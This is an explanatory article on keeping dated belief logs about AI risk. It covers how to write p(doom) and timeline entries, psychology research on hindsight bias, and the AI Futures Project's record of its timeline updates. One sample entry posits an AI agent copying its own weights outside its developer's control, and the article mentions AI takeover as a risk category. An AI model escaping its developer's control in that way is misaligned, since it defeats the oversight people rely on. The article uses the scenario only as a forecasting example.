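# Personal belief logs and dated probability updates on AI risk

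## What a belief log is and what an entry contains

A belief log is a series of dated credences or forecasts that one person keeps, in private or in public. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 100%. People who worry about AI mostly log two kinds of belief. One is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The other is a timeline, a probability distribution over when a specified AI milestone will arrive.

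The programmer Tim Tyler was presumably the first to use the term p(doom), in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning with probabilities. It remained shorthand among forum members and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about the risks of AI. People still disagree about what counts as doom.

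Most published estimates of AI risk are one-off. In September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go very badly at 25%. Readers can compare that figure with other people's, though those people may have had different events in mind. They cannot tell from it whether Amodei had become more or less worried. To tell that, they would need a second dated answer from him to the same question. Each dated answer is an entry, and two entries are enough to start a log.

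A fixed record might matter most when views change gradually. No single week then brings a shift large enough to notice, and hindsight bias (the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how strongly one had expected it) can distort one's memory of the original view. Because an old entry doesn't change, comparing it with a current one shows the full shift.

### Forms of record

The loosest form of belief log is a note to one's later self. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) wrote a reaction to an essay by Amodei on pacing AI development, partly to look back on it in a year or two. In the note, dated September 12, Ronacher worries "almost exclusively" about what AI does to people as humans, and does not expect it to cause extinction. In 2028 Ronacher will be able to tell whether the worry has grown, but it will be harder to tell whether it came true, because someone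 would first have to decide how to measure that kind of harm.

*Musings on the AI Apocalypse* (2025) is a similar note, dated December 26, 2025. Its author thinks it likely that the post will look naive when reread in ten years. In March of that year, a first try of the agent mode in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, led the author to ask what the household should do if all the author's skills became economically worthless within two to five years. The post therefore gives an event, a window of roughly 2027 to 2030, and a trigger. But the author wrote it nine months later, so the entry dates from December and the March part is a recollection.

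Many entries were not written for a log. In January 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland reconstructed the history of his and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's timelines from old forum comments, social media posts and survey answers. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group published Lifland's history in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He could find no number for 2013 to 2017, Kokotajlo's first years of thinking about the subject. Forum posts can be very casual. Young's *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, which took about thirty minutes to write, reports a p(doom) that had gone from 5% to "like 1%". Dates recalled from memory are usually vague, and the post dates the 5% only to "a couple of years ago".

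Others write on a schedule. In *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described returning to a podcast that asks its guests each January for predictions at one, three and six years. He had done "very badly" the year before. Three weeks later he made an unscheduled revision, after one engineer directing one AI agent produced a basic web page renderer in three days. He upgraded a prediction for 2029, now expecting that a small team with AI assistance would build a production-grade browser by then. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) publishes his updates on New Year's Day, as in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. People without a blog can answer the AI Digest's annual survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers the 2025 round.

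The AI Futures Project aims to publish updates roughly quarterly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), dated August 16, 2026, is labeled "2.5" because the group delayed it while finishing other publications.

PredictionBook, a website for recording predictions with probabilities, went read-only at the end of 2023, and its owner archived the code on January 10, 2024. *Notice of related project* (adam-binks, 2023) opened a discussion to announce a newer site called Fatebook. In that discussion, the head of the team maintaining PredictionBook explained that the company behind it was moving to other technology and had few developers left who could keep the site secure. Fatebook could import the old predictions, but PredictionBook let users group forecasts under a shared opening such as "Event X will happen by", and the import at first dropped this opening. One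 user complained that this left some entries almost impossible to understand, as would happen if only a date remained. The two maintainers fixed the problem within the same discussion. Still, a log meant to last until 2040 will probably outlive several websites, and a plain file with the whole sentence in every entry is safer than any of them.

Fatebook appears to be still in service. It keeps predictions private by default. When a prediction is due, it emails the user and asks them to resolve the question, which means marking it yes, no or ambiguous. The site then computes a track record, including the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities were from the outcomes. Beeminder's *Fatebook* help page explains how to set up a binding commitment to keep making predictions. A user who stops pays a fine, $5 the first time.

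Metaculus is an active public forecasting site where each question has a written resolution rule. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, ran its 2026 prediction contest there, and 1,130 people took part in the site's Spring 2026 Cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Users who log a forecast on a Metaculus question don't have to define the event themselves, but they have to accept someone else's definition. The surviving record of Kokotajlo's view in 2018 is a 30% forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Lifland converted that forecast into a median of about 2070, which he marked with a question mark, for a milestone that may not match the question's resolution rule.

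### The parts of an entry

An entry first names the event being forecast. "Doom" is too ambiguous for this, and *Disambiguating Doom* separates several of its meanings. Billions of people could die without humanity going extinct. Humanity could also survive but lose most of the potential value of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both that loss and extinction. The probability depends a good deal on which event is chosen. In April 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put roughly 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on AI takeover.

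An entry with a definition, a probability and a deadline may still leave unclear what counts as the event happening. Commenters at Astral Codex Ten argued over a forecast that gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One of them described a writing job in which chatbots could already help a great deal but hardly anybody used them. AI might be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs when employers have handed over only 5%. The forecast's wording points to ability, but the available statistics mostly measure use, so the author of an entry should say which will count. The labels for recording outcomes can also be misread. In 2021 a PredictionBook user asked the site to clarify that judging a prediction "right" meant the event had happened. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance and saw it fail to occur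 might well have clicked "right".

A deadline needs a day as well as a year, because "by 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. Where Lifland had only a year, he assumed the middle of it. The entry also needs its own date, because the deadline for "within ten years" depends on when it was written. A person who says "20% within ten years" in 2024 and again in 2027 has given a probability first for 2034 and then for 2037, and has very likely changed their mind without noticing.

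People leave out their reasons more often than any other part of an entry. In his reconstruction, Lifland lists a large move toward earlier dates by January 2024 and remarks, "I forget exactly why I updated". He also could not recall the reason for another move in mid-2024, though he thought it came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

An entry should show whether its number includes deference, which means moving one's credence toward other people's because they hold it. In June 2024, Hinton gave his independent impression as more than 50%, and 10 to 20% after taking account of what others think. Quoting either figure alone as "Hinton's p(doom)" leaves out how far he adjusted for other people's views.

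*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a forum essay from 2026, has the arithmetic in full. Its author multiplied through a chain of claims about AI to reach an "inside view" of 42.22%. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, had a median of 0.88% in a survey about AI catastrophe by 2050. The author gave them 60% of the weight:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

The two decimal places imply more precision than the estimate has, as the author more or less concedes in calling the 60% weight largely arbitrary. The method of averaging matters even more than the weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine probabilities, gives about 5% with the same inputs and weights. The inputs also measure slightly different things, since the survey asked about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and the essay is mainly about extinction.

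Still, because the author recorded the parts separately, a reader can see what changed. A year earlier, the essay's headline number was 3.38%, and the inside view, the author's own reading of the evidence, was about 37.5%. The headline number then rose fivefold, while the inside view moved by less than five percentage points. Nearly all the rest of the increase came from a decision to defer less. A reader who saw only the two headline numbers would probably have guessed that something alarming had happened in AI.

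### Mode, median and what a model puts out

A timeline is a whole distribution, and people quote it by one date or another. Suppose someone's distribution for a milestone looks like this (the figures are invented):

| Arrival | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 6% | 53% |
| 2033–2035 | 13% | 66% |
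| 2036–2045 | 16% | 82% |
| After 2045, or never | 18% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median date, by which the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, is in the middle of 2032. Both summarize the same belief, and they are about four years apart because the distribution starts at the present and has a long tail of later dates. A person with this timeline could call 2028 the most likely year and still think there is a 78% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of that year.

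Percentiles describe the spread. The 10th percentile is the date by which the person thinks there is a 10% chance the milestone will have arrived, which here is early in 2028. The 90th percentile is after 2045, unless "never" accounts for more than 10 of the remaining 18 percentage points. In that case there is no 90th percentile, because the chance of arrival never reaches 90%.

Two forecasts can be close at the early end and differ mainly in the late tail, so entries that record only the early end can make them look nearly the same. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave a distribution for when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027. Their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, and their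 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070.

Forecasters who build a quantitative model also need to distinguish the median of its simulations from the arrival date it gives when every parameter is set to its median. The AI Futures Project makes this distinction and warns that the two dates can differ significantly. For example, suppose a milestone requires two stages in sequence, and each stage independently takes one year with probability 60% or five years with probability 40%. The median for each stage is one year, so the model run with median parameters gives two years. But both stages are quick only 36% of the time. In another 48% of cases, one is quick and the other slow, for a total of six years, so the median of the simulations is six years.

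An all-things-considered forecast is what a person believes after adjusting a model's output for its flaws and for other evidence. Brendan Halstead's first entry, in the AI Futures Project's August update, is an example. The model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and recorded 60% and 80%. If the log has only the 60%, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the model or from the adjustment.

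Mixing up these quantities can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they haven't. Early in 2026, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, compared the group's old modal year with its new model's output at median parameters. Some of the apparent delay was real, but the rest was the gap between a mode and a median. That gap existed in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was already 2028.

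### Conditions

A forecast can also rest on an "if". Suppose a person thinks a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 if development runs at full speed, but 20% if governments or companies deliberately slow it, and puts 30% on such a slowdown. The unconditional forecast is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The median date is before the end of 2032 conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and later without that condition. If a treaty starts to look more likely and the chance of a slowdown rises to 50%, the unconditional forecast drops to 40%, but the conditional one stays the same because nothing about the technology has changed. Anyone reading the log later needs to know which of these forecasts an entry records.

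In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on AI going as fast as is technically feasible, because its members find that more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns. Until then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the authors explicitly assumed the opposite. The new condition is defensible, but if a serious slowdown occurs, the forecasts will no longer apply to the actual world and nobody will be able to score them in the ordinary way. The change also makes the August numbers somewhat hard to compare with earlier ones.

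The condition most often left unstated in a p(doom) estimate is that advanced AI gets built. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's October 2026 estimate of 50% applies if somebody creates artificial superintelligence. Someone who shared that estimate, but thought superintelligence only 60% likely this century and saw little danger without it, would have an unconditional p(doom) of about 30% for the century.

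### From a remark to an entry

Take somebody who says "my p(doom) is about 20%". To turn this into something another person could interpret in 2030, one has to ask the speaker a series of slightly tedious questions. Does the 20% include a world in which people survive under the control of machines? (Yes, and that is more than half of it.) By when? (This century.) Assuming that advanced AI arrives? (No, allowing for the chance that it doesn't.) Is it the speaker's own view? (It was 30% before the speaker looked at what good forecasters say.) The entry might then read:

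> On December 5, 2026, I put the probability at 20% that, before January 1, 2101, either (a) more than half of all living people die within five years, mainly through the actions of AI systems, or (b) AI systems take control of the world's major governments and people have no realistic way to get it back. Case (a) makes up 8 percentage points, and (b) without (a) makes up 12. The estimate is unconditional, so it allows for regulation, pauses and war. I give an 80% chance that AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives before 2101, and I put the probability of the event at 25% if it does and close to zero if it doesn't. My own view is 30%, but I give 40% of the weight to forecasters with good records, whose typical figure is 5%. My reasons are that developers cannot reliably check what a capable system is aiming at, and competition leaves them little time to learn.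 As a companion forecast, I give a 30% chance that by December 31, 2029, an AI agent will have copied its own weights to computers outside its developer's control and the developer will have confirmed it.

People could disagree about what "mainly" and "no realistic way" mean, and no wording for an event of this size removes all ambiguity. But a reader in 2030 would know what the 20% referred to and could check that the parts agree (80% of 25% is 20%, and so is 60% of 30% plus 40% of 5%). The entry includes a companion forecast because the main event will almost certainly still be unresolved in 2030, and the reader will want a forecast that can already be checked.

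By then the author may also have found a better definition. If so, they should answer both the old and new questions on the same day, so that a later reader can tell how much of the change in the number came from the new wording.

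## What memory does to beliefs that were not written down

Someone who did not write down a credence has to recall it later, usually after learning more. Hindsight bias can then distort the number they recall. *Hindsight bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a hypothetical voter who, in August 2008, gave Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After the election, the same voter puts the August chance at 80% or more.

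Part of such a shift can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with red and blue balls in an unknown proportion. If somebody draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each color, the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. If the fifth ball does come up blue, the urn probably holds more blue balls than red. A person who began by treating every proportion as equally likely should now say that the chance of blue on that draw was about 57%, but they would be wrong to remember having said 57% beforehand.

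### Recalling a forecast

In a study published as a journal article in 1975, Fischhoff and Beyth tested how well people remembered their forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space program. Nobody told them they would have to recall these numbers. Some students received the same list again about two weeks later, and others after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to repeat their original probabilities or, if they had forgotten one, to give the probability they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. 116 people completed both rounds.

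For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after the longer delay, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. For those, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

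These percentages count people, so they don't show how far the numbers moved. For that, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted two straight lines to the typical recollections:

recalled = 54 + 0.37 × original (events the student believed had happened)

recalled = 7 + 0.63 × original (events the student believed had not happened)

For an event the students had originally forecast at 50%, the lines predict a remembered forecast of 72.5% if it happened and 38.5% if it didn't. This 34-point gap comes mostly from what the students had since learned. Ordinary forgetting could also have pulled extreme forecasts toward the middle, but it would have done so in the same way whatever had happened on the trip. The size of the gap is approximate because a few of the points behind the lines are based on five or fewer answers.

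The students mainly forgot how often they had been surprised. By their own account of what had happened, about 10% of the events to which they had given no chance took place. Hardly any of the events they remembered putting below 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrate the harm with a person who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen, and remembers having said 50%. This person may resolve to be better prepared for events that look 50% likely, but will be just as unprepared for the next event at 30%. An accurate memory would have taught the person to expect a fair number of surprises.

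Stating a number at the time seems to have given little protection against hindsight bias. The experiment included students who had made no forecasts and were asked afterwards what they would have predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth compared these answers with the other students' median forecasts and found much the same bias. This comparison is less sensitive than following one person over time, but it suggests that a p(doom) mentioned in conversation is about as prone to hindsight bias as one never stated.

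### The size of the effect

Later reviews found a small to moderate average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. The two figures roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows how a story ended will give that ending a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

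Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the height of a mountain, than for other material, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. The average effect is therefore probably too high for news about AI, at least over the delays that psychologists usually test. A ten-year log involves much longer delays, and the Nixon study gives some reason to expect more distortion as time passes.

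Hindsight bias also appears when people recall how confident they were in themselves. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026) reports an experiment with 399 participants, whose memories of how confident they had been before a task shifted by 0.36 standard deviations toward how well they then did. Training some participants to judge their own abilities made no detectable difference to this shift. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was not, on the whole, smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

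Feeling surprised by an outcome may not warn people that they are misremembering what they expected. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants who had learned an outcome rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before, the reverse of the usual effect. Yet their memories of their original expectations still shifted toward what had happened. A forecaster could honestly say "I didn't see that coming" and still remember their earlier probability as closer to the outcome than it was.

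### Changing one's mind without an outcome

Hindsight bias requires a known outcome, and p(doom) forecasts don't have one yet. Experiments that test how well people recall their earlier views after changing their minds are more relevant here.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports a study of 128 psychology students. Early in the semester, the students rated from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only students whose ratings were near either end of the scale. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text that argued for one side, chosen at random. They rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and then tried to reproduce their first answer. The table shows the averages, with the scale reversed for believers so that 1 is the most extreme position on the student's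 original side.

| Text | First belief | Belief after reading | First belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Contradicted the student | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |

Students who read a contrary text moved 1.79 points toward the other side, and their memory of their first answer moved 1.35 points the same way. Part of that memory shift was random error in recall, which would tend to land closer to the middle because everyone started near an end of the scale. The students who read a text that agreed with them help to separate out this error, because their beliefs and memories both moved 0.42 points. Subtracting their figures leaves a belief change of 1.37 points due to the contrary text and a memory change of 0.93 points, about two thirds as large.

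A second experiment with 117 students gave a similar result. How well students remembered or understood the text was unrelated to how well they recalled their old belief. The design may have enlarged the effect, because students had written down their current belief moments earlier and could have anchored on that number.

Wolfe and Williams also describe the classic study of this kind, which Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. High school students gave their views on bussing pupils between schools for racial integration, then discussed the subject in small groups of people who agreed with one another. One person in each group was working for the experimenters and argued hard for the opposite view. The students tended to move toward that person's position, and the views they remembered starting with were closer to their new views than to their original ones. The same thing could plausibly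 happen to somebody who takes a job among people with short timelines.

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct a past attitude from their present one and an assumption about how much they are likely to have changed. Under this theory, someone who assumes stability will remember too little change, while a person who thinks of their concern about AI as a conversion may recall having been more dismissive than they were. Because the error can go in either direction, the experiments do not justify applying a standard correction to everyone's remembered p(doom).

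### Managers who had received their results

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers at a chain of food and beverage stores. These managers get regular feedback on their performance, which might be expected to keep their memories of it accurate. Every quarter, the firm ranks them against one another, pays bonuses according to rank, and sends them all the complete table. Senior managers then go through the results with them.

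In late 2015, the researchers asked managers to recall their rank in a tournament whose results had come out about two months before, and offered $1.50 for an answer within ten places. Of those who answered, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their actual one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. On average, managers remembered their rank as more than 30 places better than it was. Managers at the very top, who had no room to overestimate their rank, did not underestimate it by much either.

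The managers also predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in next time. For 77 of them, the researchers had enough earlier results to make a statistical prediction. Measured against that prediction, 48% of the managers were too optimistic and 21% too pessimistic. Managers with at least two years in the job were no more accurate than newer ones, picking the correct fifth 35% of the time compared with 36%. Managers who remembered doing better in the earlier tournament than they actually had were about 20 percentage points more likely to be overconfident about the coming one, after allowing for actual past performance.

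This is a correlation, so some other trait could produce both the rosy memories and predictions. Huffman and colleagues read it as a sign that people are motivated to remember themselves as good at their jobs. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought hindsight bias came mainly from how people process information, not from what they want to believe. For AI forecasters, the direction of a flattering error is unclear, because some would like to have worried early and others would like to have stayed calm.

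The managers had received a table showing their true ranks, but they could not consult it during the study. Someone who keeps a belief log but never opens it would also be relying on memory.

### A moving baseline

A recorded probability can stay the same while its author's sense of what is normal changes. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured a change of this kind for weather. They matched temperatures across the continental United States with more than two billion social media posts to see when people found the weather worth talking about. People posted about unusual temperatures, but posted less about the same temperatures after they had recurred for a few years. They appeared to judge what was unusual against the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier, not against longer history.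 The posts did not become correspondingly less negative, which suggests that people still minded the temperatures after they stopped remarking on them.

A forecaster may shrug at an AI incident that would have alarmed them three years ago, and a log entry from that time would show what they then found alarming. Moore and colleagues' findings may not apply to the forecaster's beliefs, because they measured what people talk about and nobody in their data stated a probability. Perception and belief can also change separately. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, a 2023 study with survey data on 1,605 people, found that those who had lived through more record-hot days perceived more excessive heat but were not detectably more likely to believe in climate change. Shrugging at an AI incident might even be the right response, since someone who fully expected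 it has already counted it in their credence and should not raise the number again when it happens.

The temperature study is therefore a reason to record one's expectations as well as one's p(doom), but it does not show that anyone's p(doom) has drifted. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, has published an entry that could serve as such a record. Alongside her probabilities for the end of 2026, she listed tasks she was pretty sure AI systems could not yet do, such as organizing a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. Such tasks may well seem ordinary for AI in a few years, but the list will still show what she thought it could not do when she wrote the entry.

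### What a written record restores

*Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that draws on this research, advises readers to write down their predictions in advance. Someone who does this no longer has to remember the probability they gave, or the date if they or the website recorded it.

People who don't record their predictions may later be unable to tell even whether they were too high or too low. Cotra found that her predictions for 2025 had been too optimistic about AI's benchmark scores and too pessimistic about its revenue. She had the impression that she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, but added, "I didn't register clear predictions so it's hard to say".

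Reasons survive only if the author wrote them down too. Lifland had forgotten his reasons for two of his moves toward earlier dates. In his history for the AI Futures Project, he guesses that he made one of them, reported in January 2024, probably because progress had been faster than expected, for example with GPT-4. That may be true, but almost anyone would guess the same about a forecaster whose timeline shortened at that time. For July 2022, he could quote an explanation from the time, that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU", two tests of AI models. A reader can check that reason against the test results and ask whether the size of the update was sensible.

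Writing reasons down may also help memory directly. In *Hindsight bias*, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked people almanac questions with numerical answers and had some of them give a reason for each answer, to see whether this changed what they later recalled. Giving a reason when making a forecast can strengthen memory of the forecast and so reduce hindsight bias.

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, tested what happens when investors see their actual records. In one study, 144 investors listed their most important trades from memory and then from their financial statements. They had forgotten 40% of the losing trades and 30% of the winning ones. In an experiment with 366 other investors, half looked up the returns on the two stocks that had affected their portfolios most in the previous year.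 The rest looked up only which sectors they had invested in. Everyone then predicted how they would do against the market over the next twelve months. Those who had seen their returns expected to beat it by 5.8 percentage points, and the others by 9.2.

Looking at the record thus removed a bit more than a third of the excess, if zero is the sensible expectation. Walters and Fernbach concede that it may have worked by denting the investors' self-image or making it harder to brag, rather than by correcting their memories. The investors also saw results, which are hard to dispute, whereas someone rereading their own old forecast can still reinterpret what they meant.

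Cotra's revenue forecast is an example. The question asked for the December 2025 revenue of three AI companies, multiplied by twelve. She predicted about $17 billion, and the answer was about $30.5 billion. Her first explanation was that she had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year. She had in fact misread it that way, and whole-year revenue came out very close to $17 billion, so she seemed to have made an excellent forecast of the wrong quantity. Then she realized that she must have reached her number by multiplying the 2024 figure supplied with the question, which was also a December figure times twelve, so her growth estimate had been too low. (She also suspected that the 2024 figure was an underestimate, which would make her error smaller.) Her log recorded the $17 billion but not the calculation, so she had to reconstruct it, and a less scrupulous author could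 have stopped at the more flattering explanation.

Writing a belief down also does not remove the sense that the outcome was inevitable. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, summarizing Roese and Vohs, lists several sources of hindsight bias. Failed recollection is a fairly minor one. People also reinforce memories that fit what they have learned, and build a simple story in which the earlier events lead to the outcome. Someone who rereads "30%" after the event can accept that they wrote it and still feel that the signs were obvious. They may then dismiss the 30% as a mistake and overlook their reasons for the other 70%. An entry helps protect against this if it includes the best case for the outcome the writer thought less likely, written while that outcome was still possible.

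## Researchers' published records of their AI timelines

Lifland's reconstruction for the AI Futures Project is probably the most detailed published series of AI timelines. It lists the median dates he and Kokotajlo gave for AGI. By AGI he means what the group now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A dash in the table means he lists no figure for that date.

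| Date of entry | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 (inferred) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 (for a "point of no return") | – |
| 2021 | 2029 (stated later) | 2060 (stated later) |
| Early 2022 | 2029 (stated later) | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
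| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early rows are the least reliable. Lifland found no record of Kokotajlo giving a median of 2070 or 2050, and inferred both from the chance Kokotajlo gave to human-level AI by 2040, which rose from 30% to 40%. The 2021 entries come from each man's later remarks about what he used to think. Lifland's 2060, for example, comes from a comment that his timelines had once resembled those of the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who gave about a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by that year.

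### Kokotajlo's moves

Kokotajlo's median shifted earlier by about 40 years between 2018 and November 2020, far more than at any time since. Lifland's history gives no reason for the shift. The release of GPT-3 in mid-2020 is an obvious possible cause, but that is only a guess.

The question also changed. The November 2020 entry gives a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which lists the things people mean by timelines, describes this as the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. It might come before AI can match top experts at everything, or after, if people keep control of such systems for a while. The drop from 2050 to 2030 therefore combines a change of mind with a change of milestone, and the two can't be separated using the surviving entries.

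Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2027 during 2022, the year he joined OpenAI. It is unclear whether he changed his mind before or after joining, because accounts of when he joined conflict. Lifland writes in a note that he joined late in the year, but Kokotajlo, in a remark quoted in the same history, says he joined early in the year, when his median was 2029.

His median then stayed at 2027 for two years. The wait he expected fell from about four and a half years to two and a half, as it should when events on balance go about as fast as a forecaster expected.

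In 2025 the median began to move later. Kokotajlo attributed the February move, from 2027 to 2028, mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They estimated when AI would master the existing tests of research engineering, then added time for each gap between those tests and real work. He suspected that he found the argument convincing because slowing gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had already shaped his intuitions.

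The group nevertheless published its scenario in April with 2027 as the central year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, and that changing it would have been annoying. In August he moved his estimate to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. By November his estimate was 2030, because events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

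Between January 2025 and January 2026, his median date for AGI moved about three and a half years later, from mid-2027 to late 2030. The full table shows that this returned it to about where it had been in late 2020, though newspapers treated the change as a retreat.

### Lifland's moves

Lifland first predicted a much later date, then moved it 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he discounted what people in AI safety told him because he thought the field tended to attract people with short timelines. He moved his date ten years earlier in July 2022 because AI did unexpectedly well on two tests. He mostly forgot his reasons for the changes he reported in January and mid-2024.

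He explained his later changes better. In December 2024 he moved his estimate from 2035 to 2032 because early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he had expected and AI systems had scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. By April 2025 two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. He put his own median for that milestone at 2030, in case the model was flawed or had left something out, and added a year to get 2031 for AGI.

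Then the group corrected its model. He moved his estimate to 2033 in July because of those corrections and evidence of what he calls "downlift" (AI tools making programmers slower). He moved it to 2035 in November because of interim results from a replacement model. Much of the change in 2025 therefore came from changes to the group's calculations. Someone who saw only the dates 2031 and 2035 might easily have assumed that AI progress had stalled.

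Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines were about 31 years apart in 2021, eleven in January 2024 and three in April 2025. They had been working together on the scenario since January 2024. Kokotajlo has said he moved his dates later because of Lifland's argument, and Lifland has said he moved his earlier partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Their agreement in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would have been.

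### April and August 2026

The next two updates focused on the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on April 2, 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved earlier by about a year and a half, which would put Kokotajlo's near mid-2029 and Lifland's near mid-2033.

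Most of the stated reasons concern the time horizon, a measure of AI ability published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks in 50% of attempts. METR had revised its method, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the horizon's fast growth since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the horizon was doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo now used four months and Lifland four and a half.

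Kokotajlo also changed his mind about how far the trend had to go. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks of about three years with 80% reliability. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, he cut this to one year. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at four months each. On that rough calculation, about a third of his move came from lowering the bar. (The group's full model is more complicated, so the real share may differ.)

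The update also mentions that some researchers at AI companies whom its authors respect kept predicting that AI research would be automated sooner than the authors expected. The authors gave this a little weight because, if nobody at the companies had thought it possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Halstead's first recorded median was January 2029. Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter, but their method changed more. They were no longer confident that they knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and they now gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

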